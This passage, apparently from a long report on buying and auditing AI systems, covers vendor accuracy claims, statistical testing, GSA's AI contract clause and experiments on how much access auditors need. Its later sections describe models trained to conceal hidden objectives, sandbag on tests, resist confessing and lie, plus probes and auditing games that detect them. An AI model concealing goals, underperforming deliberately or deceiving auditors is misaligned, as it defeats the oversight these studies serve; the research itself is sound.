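ONC said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. But many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, a hospital's contract may soon be the only thing that requires anyone to describe how well they work.

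Large hospitals can manage this because they already have lawyers and AI committees, and record suppliers want to keep them as customers. Small rural hospitals lose the most, because they could rely on the federal rule without negotiating anything. They could recover some of what they lose by buying together, or by asking their supplier for whatever it has already agreed to give a larger customer.

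### Questionnaires and certificates

A buyer who can't rely on a legal duty usually sends the vendor a questionnaire. The answers show what someone at the vendor was willing to write down, and their usefulness depends on the questions. If a question can be answered in prose, the vendor may give no figures, as happened on many of the local-government forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied.

A vendor's performance figures can mislead buyers. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to consider precision and recall as well as accuracy, and notes that non-experts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy. Suppose a city buys a tool to flag permit applications that break fire rules. Out of 1,000 applications, 50 break the rules, and the tool flags 40, of which 30 are real violations. The tool's accuracy is 97%, because it classifies 970 applications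 correctly. Its precision is 75%, because 30 of the 40 applications it flags break the rules, and its recall is 60%, because it catches 30 of the 50 violations.

- Its accuracy is 97%, because it classified 970 of the 1,000 correctly.
- Its precision is 75%, because 30 of the 40 flagged applications broke the rules.
- Its recall is 60%, because it found 30 of the 50 that did.

A tool that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate. The city cares most about the 20 unsafe buildings the tool missed, but a vendor could truthfully report the tool's accuracy without mentioning them. The questionnaire should ask for the four underlying counts (correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases), the version tested, the test date, and who chose the test cases. The buyer can then easily spot a missing answer and score it as a failure, as IQWiG did with missing drug trials.

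Vendors often answer a safety questionnaire with certificates. The Open Contracting Partnership lists certifications among the things to check in a bid, but a buyer needs to know what each one covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks, for example, who is responsible for risks, how staff assess them and what happens after an incident.

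A certificate is useful because it spares the buyer from checking whether the vendor has a procedure for incidents. A company without one will probably handle its first incident badly. But the standard sets no maximum error rate. A certified vendor could follow all its procedures, record that its permit chatbot is wrong one time in ten, accept the risk and sell the chatbot. The certificate also applies to a stated scope, which may leave out the product on offer, so the buyer should read the scope before giving the certificate any credit.

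Security approvals have a similar limit. Cloud services need an authorisation called FedRAMP before most US agencies can use them. Hickok points out that it would catch security weaknesses but do little to detect bias. ONC's certification also did not guarantee good performance, since a supplier could comply by accurately disclosing that its sepsis alert was mediocre.

### What a written claim is good for

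A vendor's document establishes what the vendor claimed, when, and about which version, which gives the buyer something to enforce. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products to hospitals and other providers. Such a case needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "fewer than 2% wrong answers on 500 permit questions, version 3.1, tested in May", because a claim like "industry-leading accuracy" is almost impossible to disprove.

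Buyers can improve a vendor's document before they know whether it is true. In one email, they can ask the vendor to replace adjectives with numbers, name the version, attach the document to the contract and have a responsible manager sign it. A vendor may want to lower a figure from its sales presentation before signing, and the difference between the two figures is useful evidence.

No document can establish that the claim is true of the product as the buyer has set it up. The developer's system card describes the model on its own, perhaps with different instructions and safeguards. The city's chatbot uses the integrator's filters and the city's documents, and residents ask it about things no tester thought of. Each of these differences can raise or lower the error rate.

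A tool can work as described and still do harm. The University of California San Francisco reported on software that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. A vendor's figures on how well the tool predicted missed appointments would not have shown this, because the harm came from what the clinics did with the predictions.

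Records of actual use can show how much a system's results depend on human reviewers. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The system may be meant to work this way, with people deciding the doubtful cases. But a health service that removed the reviewers to save money would get very different results from the same product, and it could only know this from such records.

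## Tests that buyers run, and the contract terms that allow them

A buyer can test how a product works in the buyer's own setting without the vendor's code. For software that makes predictions, old records are often enough, because the buyer already knows what happened next.

### A hospital checks a sepsis alert

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021. In its documents, Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

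*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them (a precision of 12%). It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, so its recall was 33%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, and those are the patients an alert could help most.

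Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital. Changing the alert threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and does not affect the AUC, but changing the model itself might have closed the gap. Some of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had developed the model with billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

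In October 2022 Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Later research on the original version was mixed. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did about as well as chance using only scores from before doctors had begun to act. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from what doctors had already noticed. Such an alert may still speed up care in a busy department, but it will not reliably catch cases that doctors overlook.

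### How many clean tests support a claim

Suppose a city tests its permit chatbot on 300 questions from last year's inquiries, and a permit officer finds no mistakes in the answers. The true failure rate is unlikely to be zero, but the city can work out how high it might be.

If the chatbot fails on each question with probability *p*, its chance of answering *n* questions correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The city can rule out any failure rate that would make *n* correct answers in a row less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

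With 300 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The city can say "below 1%" with 95% confidence, meaning that a chatbot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. If 2,000 residents a month use the chatbot, the result still allows up to 20 wrong answers a month. A single mistake in the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the city would then need about 475 tests in total, with no further mistakes, to support "below 1%".

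| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Marking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 5 hours |
| Below 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, has made the claim in the last row. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a hallucination being a statement that a language model has made up. The Texas attorney general investigated and announced a settlement in September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). His office had found that the figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine, but agreed that when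 it advertises an accuracy figure, it will explain what the figure means and how it was calculated.

A hospital could not have confirmed the Pieces figure, because 25,000 hours is more than 12 years' work for one person, but it could easily have found evidence against it. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance of finding any severe errors in 300 summaries would be 0.3%, so finding one would be a good reason to ask the company for its data. The same test works for less ambitious claims. If a vendor promises 2% wrong answers and the product meets that rate, a sample of 300 answers should contain about six wrong ones, and would contain 12 or more only about 2% of the time.

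The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- The questions are a random sample of those the chatbot will face.
- Each test is independent. If the officer writes 30 questions and rephrases each one ten times, and the rephrasings all succeed or fail together, the city has run 30 tests and the bound is about 10%.
- The officer spots every mistake. If officers typically catch only 80% of mistakes, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.
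- The chatbot does not change during the test or afterwards.

The city should also fix the number of tests beforehand and keep every result, because the bound doesn't hold if someone runs several batches and reports only the one with no failures.

### The General Services Administration's clause

A buyer can often run a first test on a trial account. To keep testing the product after signing, it needs permission and a technical connection to the live system. GSA has tried to obtain both for US federal agencies through contract clause 552.239-7001. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the first draft to 6 March 2026. GSA revised the draft in June and put a final text into force on 19 October. The three versions show what a very large buyer asked for and what it finally accepted.

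#### The March draft

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests at any time, with its own questions, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The tests could cover safety, bias, truthfulness or anything else the government chose. Contractors had to supply the tools for running them.

The government would own the test questions and would not have to show them to the contractor. Because the questions would count as government data, the contractor could not train a model on them either. This would avoid a weakness of public tests, whose questions may already be in a model's training data.

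The draft also required contractors to hand over documents on request, covering known biases, limitations, performance figures and the methods they used to test for political bias. But this applied only to "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a contractor that had never measured its failure rate did not have to do so. The government promised to keep confidential documents secret unless a law required their release.

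Individual agencies could negotiate changes to some parts of the draft when they placed an order. For example, they could give up notice of model changes, but not the right to test.

Some terms went well beyond requiring evidence. The draft banned foreign AI systems and gave the government a licence to use the product for any lawful purpose. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. That restriction could have made products less safe, since many safeguards against misuse are discretionary policies.

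In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that needlessly burdensome terms could "drive companies out of the Government marketplace".

#### The June draft

GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. It explained in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that the issue was complex and that it wanted comments before taking further action. Crowell describes new protections for contractors. The licence now covered only commercially available features and the purposes of the contract. A contractor would pay for removing a system after termination only if it had received written notice of a breach of the political-neutrality rules and failed to correct it. The government also had to tell the contractor enough about its findings to correct the breach.

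The June draft also stated that contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. An agency can judge a chatbot without source code or weights, and can easily tell whether a file contains them. "Trade secrets" is a much looser category. A contractor could apply the label to a list of failed tests, and the agency would have to dispute the label without seeing the list. A buyer who accepts such an exemption should add that failure rates and descriptions of harmful errors are never trade secrets, much as the European Medicines Agency lists information that drug companies can't call confidential.

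Contractors still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote in August that most contractors only integrate or use other companies' models, and that "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control." The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, asked for the rule to be phased in. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

Secret test questions, which the March draft allowed, make repairs harder because a contractor can't fix a fault if it knows only the score. But if an agency hands over every question, it can't use them again, because the contractor may fix those particular answers and nothing else. The agency could show the contractor a few failed cases, replace those with new ones and keep the rest secret.

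#### The final text

GSA issued the final text as a deviation, an immediate change to its own purchasing rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. A spokesperson said that GSA had tried to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens, clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
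|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination for a breach | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped, and only after written notice | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

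The final text keeps the government's right to run its own automated tests on the live system. The March text required the contractor to provide the tools for testing, but the final text requires only best efforts to do so, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). GSA reduced what contractors must supply or pay for, but it can still test a product and stop using it without needing any secrets from the vendor.

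The exemption for trade secrets seems to have survived, since Will compares the June and final versions in some detail and does not report its removal. That is not proof, and a contracting officer should check the clause before promising a vendor anything. A second article, *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), reports that contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA removed the list of those principles.

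A drawback of the narrower scope is that the final clause would not give a federal hospital the right to test tools like Epic's sepsis model, which is not a language model.

The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that some critics say GSA did not define clearly enough. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but told Will that officials might use the phrase against content they dislike. The government can now suspend a product at any time, so a contractor can't be sure that a suspension reflects a fault in the product. A buyer who wants vendors to take its safety tests seriously should publish the kinds of failure it will count, even if it keeps the test questions secret.

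#### Seven days' notice and a month to test

A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful. It must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and what harm it found.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, as Zava points out, so agencies may hear of a change after it has affected their users. The duty also gives a contractor no reason to look for problems. Even with full access to the product, Anthropic needed weeks to find and publish the causes of the decline in Claude Code. An integrator with no tests of its own could miss a similar decline without breaking the rule.

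Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days with a major version, or 15 days with a minor one. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

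Current notice periods leave time for this. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave developers 61 days. But OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for running tests, to shut down also on 30 November. Zava therefore advises buyers to check the retirement dates of their testing tools as well as their models, and to have their questions ready before the evaluation window opens so that they can spend it testing.

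The final clause also requires a summary of the steps an AI system took, such as which sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them. This helps buyers mark test answers. If the permit chatbot gives the wrong fee, the summary may show that it used last year's price list, which the city can replace. GSA warns in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Outsiders need deeper access to study that reasoning.

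### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, a voluntary template that grew out of terms the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. A community of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated edition in March 2025, with a full version for systems the AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract, which covers price, liability and intellectual property.

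The full version requires the supplier to test the system before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and to document the risks it found and the tests it ran. The buyer may audit the supplier's compliance. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people they affect. The Houston school district could not give such explanations when teachers disputed their scores.

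The European clauses make the vendor do most of the testing, while GSA's clause lets the buyer choose the test questions. A city without technical staff may find the European approach easier, but it would be relying on tests that the vendor designed and marked. It could combine the two by having the vendor do the technical work in the city's environment while the city's permit officers choose the questions and mark the answers.

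### What a small buyer can get

GSA can insist on its own terms because it buys for the whole federal government. Its clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. A small buyer usually has to accept the vendor's terms, which may forbid attempts to bypass a product's safeguards. The buyer should get written permission before testing the product against attacks, because the vendor may otherwise close the buyer's account.

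Some American cities may be able to use GSA's terms. GSA's March draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law, one of which lets states and local authorities use GSA's technology contracts. A city that buys a chatbot this way should ask whether the terms apply to its order.

Other buyers can ask for the parts that cost a vendor little:

- a trial of the finished product, with the city's documents and the integrator's filters in place, before the city commits to paying the full price
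- the right to repeat the test whenever it likes, within an agreed volume
- a copy of any notice that the developer sends about a change or retirement, on the day the vendor receives it
- a period in which both versions work, and the right to leave without a penalty if the new one fails the city's test
- the right to share results with other public bodies.

The trial is the most valuable of these, and a vendor that is confident in its product has little reason to refuse it. A vendor may reasonably refuse a right to suspend at any time without payment, because a customer could use it to get out of a contract it regrets. The buyer could instead ask for a right to suspend only after a failed test, for example one with more than nine wrong answers in 300. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time would exceed that limit by chance in about one test in twelve, so the contract should allow a second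 test before any payment stops.

### Where a buyer's tests mislead

Old inquiries may not resemble the questions residents will ask a chatbot. When people phoned the permit office, the clerk could ask what they meant. Chatbot users may write in other languages or paste in a whole letter from a neighbour. The city can partly address this by running the chatbot for a few weeks, with staff checking each answer before it goes out, and taking its test questions from those conversations.

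The city may also know little about how the chatbot performs for a particular group, even when the overall result is good. If 15 of the 300 questions are in Spanish and the chatbot answers all of them correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for Spanish speakers is close to 20%. The city needs 300 questions in Spanish to support the same 1% claim for them.

The rule of three does not apply to attackers, because they don't choose their questions at random. They keep trying until something works, and then use it again. A chatbot could pass 300 ordinary questions and still reveal residents' personal data every time someone enters a particular string of text. To test for this, the buyer needs a specialist who tries to break the system and reports which attacks worked and how long they took to find, since a failure found in ten minutes is much more worrying than one that took ten days.

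Updates make even a good test go out of date, so the city can repeat part of it as a precaution. Rerunning 60 randomly chosen questions every week would take five hours of marking each time and give the city about a 95% chance of catching a change that spoils one answer in 20. The city would probably miss a change that spoils one in 500.

#### Bans on publishing results

Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing their test results. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he and his colleagues published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing test results without permission, and other database companies copied the ban.

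New York's attorney general challenged a similar term in McAfee antivirus software, made by Network Associates. In 2003 a state court found the term's wording deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. The ruling was based on that wording, so it did not make all such bans unlawful.

Bans on publishing test results do little harm to the decision of the buyer who ran the tests, but the next buyer has to repeat the work or do without it. After the Michigan study, any hospital that used Epic's model could see that it needed to check its own figures. If a contract had barred publication, each hospital would have had to discover this alone. Vendors can fairly complain about careless tests, but a buyer can address this by sending the vendor the results two weeks before publication and printing any reply alongside them.

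### Tests that several buyers can use

Most small organisations will never test a model for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, but they can look up results that outside testers publish. To use those results, a buyer has to know which model the product runs on and whether the vendor can switch to another, perhaps a cheaper one, without asking. The results describe how the model behaved in the tester's scenarios, not in the city's permit chatbot. They can help a buyer rule out a model or decide what to ask a vendor, but the buyer still has to test the finished product.

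Buyers can also pool tests of the finished product. If ten cities use the same permit chatbot, each can contribute 300 questions and an officer to mark the answers. Finding no failures across all 3,000 would support a failure rate below 0.1% for the group, which no city could show with its own 300 questions. The cities would need to run the same version with the same filters, and each city's own rules and fees would still need separate checks. Their contracts would also have to let them share the results.

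## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A buyer who tests a product sends it questions and reads the answers. Outside auditors often ask for more, such as the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, because some faults may never appear in an ordinary test. Vendors resist because they fear that an auditor could copy or leak the model.

The fear has some basis. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI. Vendors have also made broader claims. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021, without offering evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, according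 to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

Experiments can settle part of the dispute over how much access an auditor needs. Researchers plant a known fault in a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and see which auditors find it.

### What an auditor sees at each level

With black-box access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so the auditor can read its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) and can fine-tune it (train it further). Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and tested the model. System cards make a little of this information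 public.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels and matched each to a standard that the code mentions:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | Standard in the code |
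|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model before release, with its filters off and in versions without safety training, and read its written reasoning | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work | Best practice |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see output probabilities and fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | State of the art |
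| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internals, and examine the filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | More innovative |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. In 2025 they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even AL1 offers much more than a customer gets. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, a customer can't tell whether it has the knowledge to help, but an evaluator with a version that never refuses can find out.

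Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly offer AL2 already. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and private arrangements may have gone further. The levels describe only access, unlike the similarly named AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports.

### An experiment that varied access, data and computing power

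Auditors also need data and computing power, which may sometimes make up for missing access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this by varying all three together.

They first chose a question for an auditor to answer, in a setting where they already knew the right answer. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to answer it from whatever the auditor could see. They repeated this for many combinations of access (ℓ), number of queries (*n*) and probe size (*p*), a stand-in for computing power. For each combination, they recorded P(ℓ, *n*, *p*), the best score of any probe design they tried.

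Combinations of access and query count with equal scores form a curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the score. A different method might score higher with the same resources, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

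#### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. The probe received 4 to 100 queries and the model's responses to them.

A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

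An auditor can measure the gap between two groups by collecting enough of the model's outputs, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs. Suppose a city buys a tool that selects permit applications for inspection, and wants to compare how often it selects applications from two groups. With *m* applications from each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is at most about 1.96 × √(0.5/*m*). To get within 2 percentage points, the city needs up to about 4,800 applications from each group, and reading the tool's weights would barely reduce that number.

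Access to a model's internals may still help an auditor decide what to test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes how a language model represents a concept internally and then checks whether the model's predictions change. The method often found substantial bias where a black-box test showed little. A second black-box test, which varied the inputs differently, confirmed the bias, so the first test had missed it partly because of the inputs it used.

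#### Falsified answers

The second task concerned a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, they found the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, so that the false response looked plausible.

They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis study. Here it is the chance that the probe gives a random false response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one.

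A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Access to the model's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average. Access to the last of the model's hidden layers, the stages of its calculation, added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, probably because it was closest to the input and kept traces of what the model had really processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

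Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is poor for a detector that needs access to every layer. An auditor would do better to prevent the substitution by running the model or watching someone run it. A buyer can also send test questions from an ordinary customer account, mixed in with normal use, so the vendor doesn't know which answers to falsify.

#### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt instructs the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly when not told to deceive. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

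| What the auditor could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer were therefore slightly more useful than 3,000 without any. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, which suggests that a lie detector needs only a small part of what white-box access provides.

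Full access helped more with Mistral's model than with Google's Gemma. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21 and the Gemma score by 0.08. Mistral's model was also the only one for which enough transcripts could make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In one kind, a model denied knowing the answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the second kind, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. When a probe had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts usually lowered its scores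 on new lies slightly, perhaps because it had learned quirks of the training examples.

An auditor who offers a lie detector should say which kinds of lies it has been tested on. A score of 0.98 on lies that a model was instructed to tell is weak evidence that the detector would catch lies the model might tell without being instructed to.

#### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, so they were tiny compared with any commercial language model. The language models in the third task were large enough to be realistic, but they had mostly lied on request. The researchers could train their probes on labelled examples, but nobody has a labelled set of the lies that a particular commercial model tells its users. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are.

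The experiment is good evidence that auditors need different resources to answer different questions, but it doesn't provide a specific number of queries or layers that a buyer could write into a contract.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors use a probe to look for a fault they have already named. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a fault and conceal it, then challenge teams to find out what the fault is.

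In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was to get high marks from the system that graded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure may have been due to bad luck or lack of skill. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, which a developer could let an auditor search without giving access to the weights.

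A second game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was again not enough to identify the sandbagging models, but the study covers only ten models and one team of auditors. Several methods that used internals looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the game itself.

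Human teams can't play the same auditing game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

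| What the agent could use | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that fix the first words of the model's reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

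In the three most successful arrangements, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. When the agent had the models write the user's messages, the models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

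The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with stronger training against confession. The agent often followed false leads, for instance when the honesty tool made models confess to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might use the same internals better.

The successful black-box tools need controls that a normal chat window lacks. An auditor has to ask the developer for the ability to write the start of the model's reply and to send text outside the chat format. The developer can provide both without revealing any weights.

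### The 2024 argument for deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for audits. At the time, outside evaluators of closed models had little other access. Some of Casper's colleagues on the paper worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would benefit from more access.

Questioning a model can reveal a fault but can't prove that none exists, because nobody can try every input. Examining the model's internals might provide better evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it can't be pandering to their politics.

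White-box access also makes attacks more efficient. An auditor can calculate which changes to the input push the model towards a harmful answer, and may find seemingly nonsensical strings that no human tester would try. Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Auditors can use documents about the training to decide where to look for problems.

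The later experiments support parts of this. Outputs alone were useless against falsified answers, and access to one hidden layer helped a lot with familiar lies. But black-box access was nearly sufficient for measuring a fairness gap. *AuditBench* also shows that an auditor can do worse with access to a model's internals than without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, who described what deeper access makes possible, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues measured what one agent achieved with the tools of early 2026.

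Neither *AuditBench* nor the three tasks tested whether access helps an auditor find attacks or recover suppressed abilities. Casper and colleagues' own evidence on attacks is mixed. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed models. Auditors without access to a closed model's internals can do the same, though they will miss weaknesses that the open model doesn't share.

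*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more modest claim that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited, which a description cannot. That claim has held up well, and it gives buyers a simple rule that an audit consisting only of interviews and documents did not test the product.

### Access without handing over a copy

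RUSI's report sets out the risks of each kind of access. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all. Their ratings are expert judgements and don't measure how often anything has gone wrong. A selection of the ratings follows, with a dash where they gave none.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
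|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

A competitor can query a model and train its own model on the answers. Every paying customer poses that risk, so a vendor that sells access to the public can hardly cite it as a reason to refuse an auditor. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could also steal the weights. Developers can reduce that second risk in four ways.

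#### On-site rooms

Auditors can work at the developer's premises, on its machines, with no way to take files away. They can have full white-box access and follow up a surprising result at once. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts.

Few audits can happen on site, because the developer has to provide secure rooms and staff to supervise, and the auditors have to travel. Auditors can also remember what they see, and those who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees who move to a competitor may pose a greater risk. Working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices in 2026 could not query the main model they were investigating.

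#### Secure enclaves

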